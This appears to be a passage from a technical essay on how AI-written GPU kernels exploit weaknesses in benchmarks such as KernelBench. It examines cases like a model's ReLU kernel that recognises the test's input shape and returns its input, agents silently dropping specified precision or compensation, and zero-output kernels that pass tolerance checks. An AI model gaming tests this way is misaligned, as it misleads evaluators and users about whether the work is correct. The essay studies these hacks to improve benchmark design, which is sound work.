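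The identity is exact if the padding is zero. In a transposed convolution, padding removes rows and columns from the edges of the output, along with any products that land there. The output length is (n − 1)·s − 2p + k for an input of length n, a filter of length k, a stride s and padding p. For example, in one dimension, input (1, 2), filter (1, 1, 1) and a stride of 2 give the full output (1, 1, 3, 2, 2). It adds up to 9, which is the input sum of 3 times the filter sum of 3. With padding of 1, the output is (1, 3, 2), which adds up to 6. The correct average is therefore 2, but the shortcut would give 3.

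The error shrinks as the image grows, because the border makes up less of it. For a 128×128 image and a 3×3 filter, both filled with ones, with the same stride and padding, the shortcut is about 1% too high. On outputs below 0.1, the error is less than 0.001, small enough to pass even KernelBench-Verified's stricter tolerance. A careful solver can make the shortcut exact again with little extra computation by subtracting the products lost at the border, which involve only the outer rows and columns.

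So a kernel for problem 44 should be labeled "genuine" only if the padding is zero or the kernel corrects for it. Zhang and colleagues state the identity as a product of sums and a scalar, with no border term. When two language models reviewed the fast kernels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged eight that the other model did not. Zhang and colleagues describe these eight as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions that stay within tolerance on every hidden test. Some of them may well have ignored the padding.

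### What the benchmark makers did

Benchmark makers had noticed degenerate problems well before the KernelBench-Verified exclusions. In early 2025, METR filtered out 45 of the 250 problems in Levels 1 to 3. It removed problems whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors could swamp the result. It also removed problems whose outputs barely changed with the random seed, because a solver could store one answer and return it every time, and problems whose outputs were nearly uniform along an axis, which it called "unrealistically easy to optimize".

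One of METR's examples is mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns n numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. Another is relu(x − 2), which is zero for every x up to 2 and so is nearly constant on typical test inputs. Replacing it with a constant is a shortcut that depends on the input values, since a larger input would give a wrong result. METR fixed some problems by varying the weights or randomizing the variance of the inputs, and said many of those it removed could probably be fixed the same way.

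The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab took up the repairs in version 0.1 of KernelBench, where it gives the number of problems METR removed as 43. Its rule was to replace a problem only if nothing could fix it. It kept redundant operations and drastic reductions if they reflected "standard real-world usage", such as classification, or exposed an interesting edge case. In Level 1, the lab corrected loss functions and removed scaling factors that had pushed outputs close to zero, and it replaced two problems. In Level 2, it changed sequences that cancelled themselves out:

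- a softmax applied after a global mean, which produced only ones
- a transposed convolution that enlarged an image, followed by pooling that shrank it again
- a second normalization that had no effect after the first

The lab moved the reductions, restored missing linear layers and said that every problem's output should now vary with the input. The repairs were incomplete, because the outputs of the three problems that Zhang and colleagues excluded in 2026 did not vary. Normalizing twice may also be redundant only at the start of training, for the same reason as in problem 23. If each normalization has its own scale and shift, the second can change the output once training has changed them.

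In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a system of language models on all 200 problems in Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when they left out the problems they considered contaminated. Their filters resemble METR's, but they also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which reference implementations were inherently inefficient or contained redundant steps.

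They print two kernels as examples of exploitation. One achieves a 51x speedup on the diagonal-matrix problem, and Ouyang and colleagues had presented it as a good algorithmic improvement. The other achieves a 124x speedup on a problem that reduces each position to a single number and then takes the softmax of that number. The softmax of one number x is eˣ/eˣ = 1, so the kernel writes tanh(1) times a constant. The source code still contains the loops for the whole transposed convolution, but nothing uses their result. A compiler can delete such loops, and the speedup suggests that it did.

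The drop from 3.13x to 1.49x measures more than the effect of simplification, because the filters also reject ordinary sequences, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an addition and a ReLU, where much of the available gain comes from fusion. The filters reject 19 Level 1 problems and about 70 of the 100 Level 2 problems, and most of the Level 2 rejections rest only on Claude's judgment of the reference code. One rejected Level 1 problem calculates GELU in several separate steps, and Zhang and colleagues use GPT-5.5's 8.5x kernel for it as their example of a genuine optimization.

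The table of rejected problems does weaken the case for keeping problem 44. In the original release, it failed every numerical filter, including the one for outputs between −0.01 and 0.01. With KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01, a kernel that returned zeros would have passed. The output did depend on the input, but too weakly for the check to notice. (The table marks problem 83 only as inefficient, although a constant output should have failed the numerical filters too.)

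Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, with nine operations from real networks. It tests several input sizes and ways of initializing the weights, with a tolerance of 0.00001. In its linear-layer task, the biases start at random nonzero values. Varying the scales and shifts in problem 23 would expose both solutions that return zeros and solutions that return the average of the shifts. The tight tolerance would catch most uncorrected border errors on problem 44.

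Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, present the diagonal-matrix problem as a showpiece. Their model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote code that cut the work from order N²M to order NM and ran 64 times as fast as the reference. Their prompt requires the new code to match the reference exactly and forbids caching results or changing the problem's dimensions, but it does not forbid simplification. Simplification is also absent from their list of reward hacks, which contains extra GPU queues that the timer does not measure, results computed only after timing ends, reduced problem dimensions and cached results.

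Across all 250 problems, CUDA-L1's speedup has a mean of 3.12x, a median of 1.42x and a maximum of 120x. The mean is well above the median because a minority of problems have very large gains. On Level 2, the mean is 3.55x, but three-quarters of the problems are at or below 2.05x. Even if every problem in the lower three quartiles had the highest speedup possible for its quartile, the top quartile would have to average about 9.6x. Gains of that size could come from simplification, fusion or both, and the averages don't show which. The median is a better guide than the mean to what CUDA-L1 would do for a typical program.

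During training, Li and colleagues limit the influence of any large speedup, "whether legitimate or not", by standardizing each reward and cutting it off at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. This stops a 120x simplification from dominating what the model learns, and nobody has to judge whether it is legitimate. Without such a limit, Kevin's reward formula would give 235.3 for returning zeros on problem 83 and 1.5 for a fused kernel that runs at 1.2x.

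### The compiler's standard and the benchmark's purpose

These speedups can be defended because removing unnecessary work is a large part of optimization. Compilers delete code whose result is never used and replace expressions with constants when they can prove the value. An engineer who replaces a matrix multiplication with row scaling has done better than one who writes the fastest possible multiplication. Zhang and colleagues accept this in principle, since their instructions to language-model reviewers list algebraic simplification as legitimate if the output is mathematically equivalent.

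Zhang and colleagues object to crediting the zeros as kernel-writing skill because they reflect "only specification analysis". Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) make the objection more general in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, where they say a task is valid if it is solvable "if and only if" the agent has the capability being tested. Their checklist also requires test inputs that affect the output. Problem 83 fails both requirements as a test of kernel writing, since its output is zero whatever the input, and a model that has never produced a working convolution could still get 235x by filling memory with zeros.

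By that standard, though, the diagonal-matrix problem is also suspect, since most of the gain comes from reading the code. Whether that is a flaw depends on what capability the benchmark is meant to measure. If the aim is to measure how much models can speed up real programs, reading the code is part of the job, and what matters is how often real programs contain such redundancy. METR had this aim and still removed the degenerate problems. Redundant multiplications by zero do occur in real code, and an engineer should get credit for finding them. But a network that ignores its input is almost certainly a mistake. Making it 235 times as fast helps nobody, so the most useful response is to tell its owner.

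Benchmark makers can reasonably disagree about how much credit a valid simplification deserves, but a shortcut also has to be valid in the first place. The cases differ in when they give the right answer:

| Shortcut | Correct for | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros on problems 80 and 83 | All finite values and all weights | The calculation produces an infinity or NaN |
| Product of sums on problem 44, corrected for the border | All finite values and all weights, up to rounding | The calculation produces an infinity or NaN |
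| Average of the shifts on problem 23 | Any shifts, with equal scales in each group | Training makes the scales unequal |
| Zeros on problem 23 | PyTorch's starting scales and shifts | Training changes them |
| Product of sums on problem 44, ignoring nonzero padding | Outputs where the border error is within tolerance | The image is small or its border values are large |

A compiler's rules are a good guide here, because a compiler has to preserve the program's behavior for every input it might receive. By default, C compilers do not replace x − x with zero for floating-point numbers, because x might be infinite or NaN. Programmers can switch on a setting that assumes finite values, and most people optimizing a neural network would accept that assumption. With it, a compiler could return zeros on problems 80 and 83, but it could do so on problem 23 only if someone had fixed the weights at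 their starting values. PyTorch's compiler evidently kept most of the work in Sakana AI's measurements, since the kernel that was 112 times as fast as eager mode was still 72 times as fast as torch.compile.

The uncorrected shortcut on problem 44 is different because it changes the function and relies on the error being too small for the check to detect. Such an approximation may be useful, but the solver should present it as an approximation, and the user, rather than the benchmark's tolerance, should determine whether the error matters.

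Zhang and colleagues do not apply the distinction consistently. Gemini Flash wrote a kernel for a network called NetVLAD, which produces 32 vectors, scales each to length 1, joins them and scales the result to length 1. Joining 32 vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length √32, so the kernel replaced the last step with division by √32. The shortcut fails only if one of the vectors is zero or close to it. Zhang and colleagues class this kernel as a genuine hack, but they attribute the zeros on problem 23 to a flaw in the problem. If the constant is the kernel's only departure from the reference, it is safer than the zeros, because it would normally stay correct after training, unlike the zeros.

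## Lowering numerical precision to run faster

The algebraic shortcuts in the previous section were exact except for rounding, which hardly mattered there. When a solver gains speed by computing with fewer bits, rounding is the only point in dispute. The timing is accurate and the formula is correct, but the answers differ slightly, and people disagree about how much difference is acceptable.

### What fewer bits save

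A number in BF16 or FP16 takes half as much memory as one in FP32, so a kernel that spends its time moving data can run up to twice as fast. KernelBench's ReLU problem has 4096 × 393,216 input values. Reading and writing them once in FP32 moves 12.9 gigabytes. At the 4.8 terabytes per second that Zhang and colleagues give for the H200 chip, that takes at least 2.7 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 in BF16. But a submission can't get this saving on its own, because the input arrives in FP32 and the kernel has to read all of it.

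Matrix multiplication gains more from lower precision. At about 20 trillion FP32 operations per second, an A100 takes at least 6.9 milliseconds to multiply two 4096×4096 matrices. Its Tensor Cores do BF16 arithmetic 16 times as fast, which cuts the minimum to 0.43 milliseconds. Moving the matrices in FP32 takes about 0.13 milliseconds, so a kernel can read FP32 values, round them to BF16 on the chip and still get nearly the full speedup.

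### A sum that stops growing

The price is rounding error, which can do the most damage in the accumulator, the variable that holds a running sum. Take 4,096 values of 1/1024 each, whose exact sum is 4:

```python
total = np.float16(0)
for _ in range(4096):
    total = np.float16(total + np.float16(1/1024))
print(total)    # 2.0
```

Suppose a kernel starts at zero and adds 1/1024 to an FP16 accumulator 4,096 times. The correct total is 4, but the sum is exact only until it reaches 2. Between 2 and 4, neighboring FP16 numbers are 1/512 apart, so 2 + 1/1024 lies midway between two of them, and the standard rule for ties rounds it back to 2. The remaining 2,048 additions change nothing. A BF16 accumulator stops increasing even earlier, at 0.25, while an FP32 accumulator reaches 4. All three formats can hold 1/1024 exactly, so the entire error comes from the accumulator. Well-designed low-precision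 kernels therefore multiply 16-bit inputs but add up the products in FP32.

The order of the additions matters too. If a kernel adds the values in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets 4 even in FP16. GPU kernels split long sums among many threads, so a correct kernel will rarely match the reference bit for bit, and benchmarks need a tolerance for this reason alone.

### Two flawed problems in KernelBench-Hard

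Arledge documents two problems in *KernelBench-Hard* on which a numerical shortcut earns a high score. One is the FP8 matrix multiplication from the section on vendor libraries. The problem specifies the E4M3 format and BF16 accumulation, but agents compute in BF16 and skip quantization, which rounds each value to one that FP8 can hold. Arledge calls this a downcast, but BF16 has twice as many bits as FP8. Rounding 0.3 to E4M3 gives 0.3125, an error of 4%, while rounding it to BF16 gives about 0.3008, an error of 0.3%.

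The shortcut therefore makes the answer more accurate than the task required. A check would need a tolerance tighter than FP8's rounding error to detect it. If the inputs already hold FP8 values, even that check would fail, because BF16 can exactly represent every E4M3 number and every product of two of them. Arledge reports that a judge model catches some of these submissions but not all.

The objection is that the solver has avoided the hard part. Tensor Cores that support FP8 generally process it at twice the BF16 rate, so a BF16 kernel should reach at most half of the FP8 peak. Arledge says the shortcut reaches about 80–90% of peak, which is hard to interpret because the score is defined against the FP8 peak. He may mean the BF16 peak instead.

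BF16 arithmetic might be fine for someone who stores weights in FP8 only to save memory. The benchmark's seventh problem is built around that kind of mismatch, combining 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations. But BF16 arithmetic doesn't meet the request if the user needs FP8 speed, or outputs that match a model tuned with FP8 rounding.

The other flawed problem is a softmax with Kahan compensation, a method of adding numbers that keeps track of what rounding has discarded. For each new value x, with running sum s and correction c, it does the following:

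```python
y = x - c          # put back what the last step lost
t = s + y          # the low digits of y may be lost here
c = (t - s) - y    # work out what was lost
s = t
```

In the FP16 example, the sum reaches 2 and the next addition loses 1/1024. The correction stores that loss, so the following step adds 1/512 instead of 1/1024, and the final answer is 4. In exact arithmetic, t − s equals y, so c is always zero, and a solver who applied ordinary algebra would delete three of the four operations.

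Agents did leave the compensation out. Their kernels passed and ran about twice as fast, because the error shows up only at extreme magnitudes that the test inputs do not reach. (Arledge classes the problem as memory-bound, and extra arithmetic should cost little in a kernel that is waiting for memory. A 2x gain suggests that the compensated kernels were instead waiting on their chains of dependent additions.)

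An FP32 softmax over a few thousand values rarely needs compensation, and an engineer could sensibly recommend removing it. But the task specifies compensation, so a solver who removes it without saying so is presenting an ordinary softmax as a fast compensated one.

### Losing accuracy without changing the format

A kernel can also lose accuracy while staying in FP32 throughout. GroupNorm needs the variance of each group of values, which a programmer can calculate in two ways:

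Var(X) = E[(X − μ)²] = E[X²] − μ²

The first form requires the mean μ, so a simple kernel reads the data twice. The second requires only one read, because the kernel can sum the values and their squares in the same pass. The two forms are equal in exact arithmetic, but the second may subtract two large, nearly equal numbers, leaving mostly rounding error. This is called catastrophic cancellation.

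The values 4,095 and 4,097 have a mean of 4,096 and a variance of 1. FP32 can represent every whole number exactly only up to 16,777,216. It stores 4,095² = 16,769,025 exactly but rounds 4,097² = 16,785,409 down by one. After further rounding, the average of the squares is 16,777,216. This equals 4,096², the square of the mean, so the calculated variance is 0. GroupNorm then divides by √ε instead of 1. With PyTorch's default ε of 0.00001, the outputs are about ±316 instead of ±1.

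GPT-5.5 used the one-pass formula in its kernel for Level 2 problem 37, which applies Swish (a smooth activation function), a bias and GroupNorm. Zhang and colleagues tested the kernel on rescaled inputs:

| Inputs | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Standard, between 0 and 1 | Below 0.0001 |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0.236 |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | 0.089 |

They blame cancellation for the error at the larger scale and a variance close to the rounding limit for the error at the smaller one. This explanation is incomplete. The relative error of the one-pass variance is roughly

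0.00000006 · (1 + μ²/σ²),

and multiplying every value by 3 multiplies μ² and σ² by nine, so the ratio stays the same. Swish and the fixed bias come before the normalization and can change the ratio, but probably not by enough. Normalized values rarely exceed 4, so an error of 0.236 implies that the variance was off by more than a tenth. For cancellation alone to cause that, the mean would have to be roughly a thousand times the standard deviation, which is unlikely with inputs below 3. The kernel may well contain a second fault.

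The same formula appears in the fused BF16 kernel for problem 94, which Zhang and colleagues present as a success with a 1.70x speedup. That kernel clamps its values to between −1 and 1 shortly before normalizing them and converts them to FP32 for the sums. So the one-pass formula is safe for some data but gives badly wrong results on other data, and a solver who sees only one input distribution cannot tell which kind the user has.

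There is little reason to take the risk, because Welford's algorithm also needs only one pass. For the n-th value x, it calculates δ = x − μ, where μ is the running mean, adds δ/n to μ, and then adds δ · (x − μ), with the new μ, to a running total. Dividing the total by the number of values gives the variance. The algorithm takes more arithmetic, but this adds little time in a memory-bound kernel.

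### Rules that forbid, flag or require low precision

Saba, Li and colleagues (2026) set the strictest rule in *CuTeGen*, a system in which a language model writes kernels from NVIDIA's CuTe templates. They inspected every kernel by hand and left out any speedup that came from lowering precision below the reference "or otherwise altering the underlying computation". They also prompted the model to preserve precision, and none of CuTeGen's best kernels lowered it.

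Saba and colleagues ran CudaForge, an earlier system, for comparison. It lowered precision in 24% of cases, often by multiplying in FP16 or BF16 while adding in FP32. They describe the 24% in one place as a share of the cases with a speedup and in another as a share of all tasks, so it could mean anything from about a dozen kernels to about 50. Many of these kernels passed KernelBench's check.

They passed because the tolerance is much larger than the typical rounding error. Suppose each output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of 4,096 products of numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so outputs are around 1,024. Rounding the inputs to BF16 and adding in FP32 gives a typical error of about 0.045. KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of 0.01 + 0.01 × 1,024, or about 10, and the tolerance of 0.001 in KernelBench-Verified allows about 1. With FP16 inputs, the typical error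 is about 0.006, which would pass even at a tolerance of 0.0001.

Mixing positive and negative inputs would make the check much stricter. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, the typical error is the same, but the outputs scatter around zero. For an output close to zero, the original tolerance shrinks to about 0.01, and many BF16 results would fail. The hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified do not mix signs, because they multiply every floating-point input by the same factor, and negating both matrices leaves their product unchanged.

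KernelBench's maintainers have since added an automatic check for lowered precision. simonguozirui (2025), in *Static Kernel Code Checker*, describes a program that searches the code for suspicious text patterns. It is optional, and users decide which groups of patterns lead to rejection and which only to a warning. That flexibility is useful because a text pattern can reveal a conversion to FP16 but not whether the user wanted one. Applied to the cases so far, the approaches give different verdicts:

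| Approach | FP16 multiplication in an FP32 task | BF16 arithmetic in an FP8 task | One-pass variance in FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuTeGen's manual audit | Excluded | Excluded only as an altered computation | Excluded if the reviewer counts it as altered |
| KernelBench's pattern search | Flagged if the pattern is on the list | Probably missed, since precision rises | Missed |
| Tolerance check alone | Usually accepted | Accepted | Accepted on standard inputs |

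Other tasks avoid the dispute by naming the format. *Problem 1 FP8 Groupwise GEMM* (2025), from a contest run by the chip maker AMD, specifies FP8 matrices, FP32 scale factors and a BF16 result. Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations hosted by the UK's AI Security Institute, includes a version of Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark that can be set to FP32, FP16 or BF16 precision.

When the reference already uses a low-precision format, a solver can't gain speed just by switching to it. Zhang and colleagues repeated their tests with the reference, inputs and prompt all set to BF16. GPT-5.5's speedup on Level 2 rose from 0.85x to 1.63x, which they attribute to fusion, since moving data takes a larger share of the time when multiplication is faster. The share of Level 2 problems it solved correctly fell from 99% to 84.5%, so writing accurate code in a low-precision format takes separate skill.

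### Accepted kernels inside whole models

How much harm these small errors do depends on what happens to them later in the network. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,160 kernel implementations from CUDA-L1 and the KernelBench leaderboard. All had passed the usual check, with a tolerance of 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. In each trial, they used one of these kernels to replace an operation everywhere it occurred in a model, then compared the model's final answers with the original's on the same inputs. They ran 2,739 trials on 13 models for language, images and speech.

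At least one answer changed in 55.28% of the trials, and at least one correct answer became wrong in 41.66%. But only 0.07% of answers changed in the median trial, and accuracy moved by no more than half a percentage point in 94.7% of trials. Accuracy fell by more than half a point in 121 trials and rose by more than half a point in 24.

In 11 trials accuracy fell by more than 50 points. Gemma-4-E4B, a small language model from Google, fell the most, from 67.0% to 5.5% on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Rounding probably did not cause most of these collapses. In two of the Gemma trials, 840 of the 1,000 questions produced an infinite or undefined score. In the image model ConvNeXT, two kernels for the linear layers lowered accuracy by about 52 points on one dataset, and their average error in the model's output scores was 0.80 in FP32, FP16 and BF16. A rounding error would grow as the format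 got coarser. A third kernel's average error did grow this way, from 0.0000002 to 0.003, and that kernel did not lower accuracy. The two bad kernels more likely contain a bug that the check missed, so they are stronger evidence against the tests as a whole than against the tolerance.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, say more about rounding:

| Format | Tolerance | Answers changed in the median trial, by model | Largest drop in accuracy |
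|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.1 points |
| FP16 | 0.01 | 1.9–5.9% | 0.9 points |
| BF16 | 0.01 | 14.1–33.5% | 2.2 points |

The four language models write out their reasoning on GSM8K, so one changed word can change the rest of the solution. FP16 and BF16 have the same tolerance, yet BF16 changed about six to eight times as many answers. BF16's rounding steps are eight times as large, which suggests that most of the changes come from ordinary rounding in the format and few from kernels whose errors approach the tolerance limit. A changed answer is not necessarily worse, because the original BF16 model also rounds at every step and its answers can also be wrong.

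To see what would happen if a kernel did use up its tolerance, Wang and colleagues kept the original kernels and added random noise to their outputs. With noise of up to 0.01 per value in Gemma-4-12B, running in FP16 on MMLU, the effect depended heavily on where they added it:

| Where the noise was added | Answers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after attention | 73.6% | −47.0 points |
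| Softmax inside attention | not compared here | −7.9 points |
| Linear layers | 3.7% | −1.2 points |
| Final layer, which scores the next word | 0% | 0 |

Real kernel errors are rarely random and independent, so these figures do not predict what a particular kernel will do. They show that an error of 0.01 can be harmless in one place and ruinous in another, and a benchmark that tests an operation on its own cannot account for where the user will put it. Wang and colleagues did not try other tolerances, so their results do not establish a safe one.

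### Whether passing the tolerance is permission

A solver can argue that the tolerance is part of the task, so any kernel within it meets the requirements. This is a good argument for the original KernelBench, which says that its generous tolerance leaves room for lower precision, such as FP16.

Elsewhere, the tolerance is usually meant only to allow for adding numbers in a different order. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.001 for this reason, estimating that long sums and the steps after them can produce errors of up to 0.0006. In FP16 and TF32, the gap between 1 and the next larger number is 0.00098, so a tolerance that allows for legitimate reordering is also large enough to hide a change of format.

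Tightening the tolerance does not solve this. At a tolerance of 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 problems fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. Zhang and colleagues explain that the average rose because the stricter check mostly removed large reductions on which its kernels were slow. Some of the rejected kernels may have cut precision, but a threshold alone cannot separate them from kernels that only added numbers in a different order.

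Passing a correctness check also doesn't make an optimization legitimate, because wrong outputs can pass too. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a fused kernel for a linear layer, dropout and softmax that appeared to run 104 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel was reading garbage data, but it passed every check until Wafer tested whether repeated runs gave the same result. Softmax outputs over 4,096 values average 0.00024, so a row of zeros would pass an absolute tolerance of 0.001, just as zeros would have passed on the original problem 44.

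Like the uncorrected shortcut on problem 44, lower precision is legitimate if the person who set the task agreed to the loss of accuracy. They can do so by stating the format or explicitly inviting lower precision. If they did neither, the solver should keep the reference's precision, or offer the faster version separately and name the format it uses.

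## Writing code for known shapes and known inputs

KernelBench shows the solver the test's tensor dimensions and the code that generates its input values. A solver can use the dimensions to write faster code that still computes the right function, or use the values to avoid computing it. The two can look the same in the source code because both leave constants that match the test.

### What a fixed size makes possible

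Suppose each GPU thread has to combine the values of C channels. A CUDA programmer can write the loop in two ways:

```cuda
for (int c = 0; c < C; ++c) { ... }     // C is known only when the program runs

#pragma unroll
for (int c = 0; c < 64; ++c) {          // 64 is known when the code is compiled
    if (c >= C) break;
    ...
}
```

The compiler can fully unroll the second loop by writing out 64 copies of the body and dropping the counter. A thread can then keep an array of intermediate values in registers, the fastest storage on the chip. The compiler has to know every array index in advance to do this, because a running program cannot calculate which register to read. Otherwise, it puts the array in slower memory.

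Known dimensions also help with loading data. A GPU thread can fetch four 32-bit numbers in one instruction if their address is a multiple of 16 bytes. Rows of 64 numbers, stored one after another, all start at such an address. With rows of 65, the second row starts 260 bytes in, so the thread can't use this instruction there.

GPT-5.5 used the second kind of loop on Level 2 problem 92, a convolution with 64 output channels followed by five operations, ending in a log-sum-exp over the channels. Its kernel fuses everything after the convolution and runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues credit the fixed bound with much of the speedup, but they do not time the same kernel with a variable bound, so the 2.2x also includes the gain from fusion.

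The kernel handles fewer than 64 channels correctly but ignores any beyond the 64th. With 128 channels of equal value, the log-sum-exp would be too low by ln 2, or about 0.69, and the user would get no error message.

In an audit of 453 fast kernels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 itself both judged this a hack. Zhang and colleagues overruled them because the kernel is correct for the stated configuration and fixed loop bounds are standard CUDA practice. But the judges had followed their instructions to consider whether a kernel was correct for arbitrary inputs and not only for the shapes in the test. The disagreement arose because those instructions described a stricter task than the benchmark does.

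The same two judges also flagged GPT-5.5's 1.7x kernel for Level 3 problem 32, a vision transformer, and Zhang and colleagues overruled them again. The kernel's loop stops at 128, the width of the network's internal vectors in the test, but the module's default width is 512. A user who created the new module without specifying a width would get dot products that leave out 384 of their 512 terms. This makes the case for calling the kernel legitimate weaker than in problem 92, where the number of channels has no default and users have to choose one.

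### How much solvers gain from exact sizes

Zhang and colleagues argue that CUDA kernels depend on known dimensions for their speed, and that testing other shapes would measure robustness instead of optimization. But models often make little use of known dimensions. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models wrote three types of CUDA kernel for ten input sizes, with 20 kernels per size. They mostly reused the same few tiling values, which set how large a block of data the kernel works on at a time, regardless of input size. Three values covered up to 78% of the matrix-multiplication kernels, and an automatic search found values that produced faster kernels.

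Solvers can also find large speedups without exact sizes. *KernelShift* (Huang, Du et al., 2026) gave coding agents 99 kernels for Arm processors with only symbolic dimensions, such as M and N. The score is the geometric mean speedup over hidden workloads, many with dimensions recorded from real models, and is zero if any output is wrong. The best agent's code ran 2.74 times as fast as the hand-optimized kernels in ncnn, a widely used vision library, but no agent matched the average speed of Arm's own specialist kernels. These kernels run on CPUs, and fixed sizes may matter more on GPUs.

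A kernel tuned for one input shape can lose its advantage on another. Lange and colleagues optimized kernels for a single configuration and then timed them on other shapes. Their kernels for layer normalization and for a linear layer with ReLU performed worse there, while the one for a block of the image network ResNet kept its advantage.

A kernel can also depend on a particular size by accident. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical mistakes in working kernels to see which tests would find them. One mistake was in a softmax kernel that processes each row in a block whose length is a power of two. When a row is shorter than the block, the kernel should fill the gap with −∞, because e^(−∞) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. The faulty version fills it with zeros. For the row (0, 0, 0) in a block of four, it returns ¼ for each value instead of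 ⅓. A row of 256 leaves no gap, so the answer is right. The faulty kernel passed all ten tests at regular sizes and failed six of ten at awkward ones, such as 3.

The result shows that code can pass a test at one size and still fail at others. Because Sarkar wrote the bugs, it doesn't show how often models make them. Testing at one size is acceptable for KernelBench, whose makers wanted specialized kernels, but a library has to work at whatever sizes its users choose.

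### A ReLU that returns its input

GPT-5.5's 374x kernel for the ReLU problem also contains the test dimensions, but they serve a different purpose. In outline:

```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
        return x                          # right only if nothing is negative
    return fast_relu.fast_relu_cuda(x)    # a real ReLU for every other shape
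```

A tensor's shape doesn't determine the signs of its values. In problem 92, the number 64 helps the compiler produce better code for the same calculation, but here the code uses the numbers to recognize the test, whose inputs happen to lie between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate and point to the working ReLU kernel on the last line. Because of that line, the code is wrong only at the tested shape, so testing at other shapes would not expose the shortcut.

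A legitimate version would have to check all 6.4 gigabytes of the input for negative numbers. Reading that much data takes at least 1.3 milliseconds on the H200, about half the minimum time for reading the input and writing the output. So this version could be at most about 2x faster than a ReLU that already runs at the hardware limit. It would still return the caller's own tensor instead of a new one, so a later change to the output would also change the input.

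To catch shortcuts like this, Zhang and colleagues run each kernel on four versions of the test inputs:

| Inputs | Intended to expose | ReLU shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary bugs | Passes |
| Multiplied by 3 | Overflow and accumulated rounding error | Passes |
| Multiplied by 0.01 | Underflow and division by tiny variances | Passes |
| Multiplied by −1 | Code that assumes positive values | Fails, with errors up to 1.0 |

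The negation test exposed the most failures for every model. Across seven models, 35 of the 250 problems had at least one kernel that passed on the original inputs and failed on another version, and 26 of those problems were in Level 1. Some of these kernels had numerical faults, such as the one-pass variance in problem 37, rather than shortcuts. The hidden tests lowered GPT-5.5's mean speedup on Level 1 from 1.37x to 1.17x against the original baseline. The ReLU kernel probably accounts for about a third of that drop, since one 374x result raises a geometric mean over 100 problems by 6%.

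Since none of the four versions mixes signs, a kernel could look at one number and guess the rest:

```python
return x if x[0, 0] >= 0 else torch.zeros_like(x)
```

This hypothetical ReLU would pass all four tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a solver could anticipate their fixed transformations. Inputs with random signs would close this gap.

They found four kernels that had passed the hidden tests but that they considered hacks. For those problems, they removed the input generator, the dimensions and the other test settings from the prompt, leaving only the module and general notes on the shape of its inputs. When the models tried again, none of the four shortcuts reappeared.

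This is modest evidence that hiding the inputs works. One of the four kernels had replaced the random starting state of an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with zeros. A model can do that without seeing any inputs, so a second attempt with the old prompt might have fixed it too. The shorter prompt also leaves out the dimensions, which Zhang and colleagues consider essential for fast kernels, and they don't report how fast the new kernels were. A prompt that gave the dimensions but not the distribution of the values would address the abuse more directly.

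### A cumulative product that stops at zero

Another of the four hacks is GPT-5.5's 4.3x kernel for Level 1 problem 90. The task is to calculate running products along each row of a 32,768 × 32,768 matrix. The kernel first fills the output with zeros, and then each thread works along one row. Rewritten in Python, the thread's work is:

```python
running = 1.0
for col, value in enumerate(x[row]):
    running = running * value
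    out[row, col] = running
    if running == 0:
        break                   # the rest of the row is already zero
```

The test values u are uniform between 0 and 1, so ln u averages −1 and the product of the first n values is typically around e⁻ⁿ. The smallest positive FP32 number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, or e⁻¹⁰³, so the product usually rounds to zero after a little over 100 columns, and the kernel skips the remaining 99.7% of the row.

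Zhang and colleagues class this as a hack, but the early exit is correct for all finite inputs. Once the running product is zero, multiplying it by any finite number gives zero again:

| Value after the product reaches zero | Full calculation | This kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite number | 0 | 0 |
| Infinity | NaN | 0 |
| NaN | NaN | 0 |

A negative number would turn 0 into −0, but the two compare as equal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly objected that inputs of 1 or more would leave false zeros at the end of the row; the loop stops only if the product has reached zero. GPT-5.5, judging its own kernel, correctly named infinities and NaNs as the exceptions.

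Zhang and colleagues also say the product vanishes within about 150 columns under all four hidden distributions. This cannot be true for inputs multiplied by 3. The average logarithm is then ln 3 − 1, or about 0.1, so the products tend to grow and exceed the FP32 range after roughly 900 columns. According to a footnote in the same paper, the ×3 test was dropped for this problem because the reference output was not usable. The kernel therefore never ran on inputs that would keep it from stopping early.

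Such inputs probably wouldn't make the kernel's answers wrong, but they could make it slow. Neighboring threads work on different rows, so they read addresses 128 kilobytes apart, and GPUs are fastest when neighboring threads read neighboring addresses. On a table of growth factors close to 1, the product might never reach zero, and the kernel could well be slower than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues time every kernel only on the original inputs.

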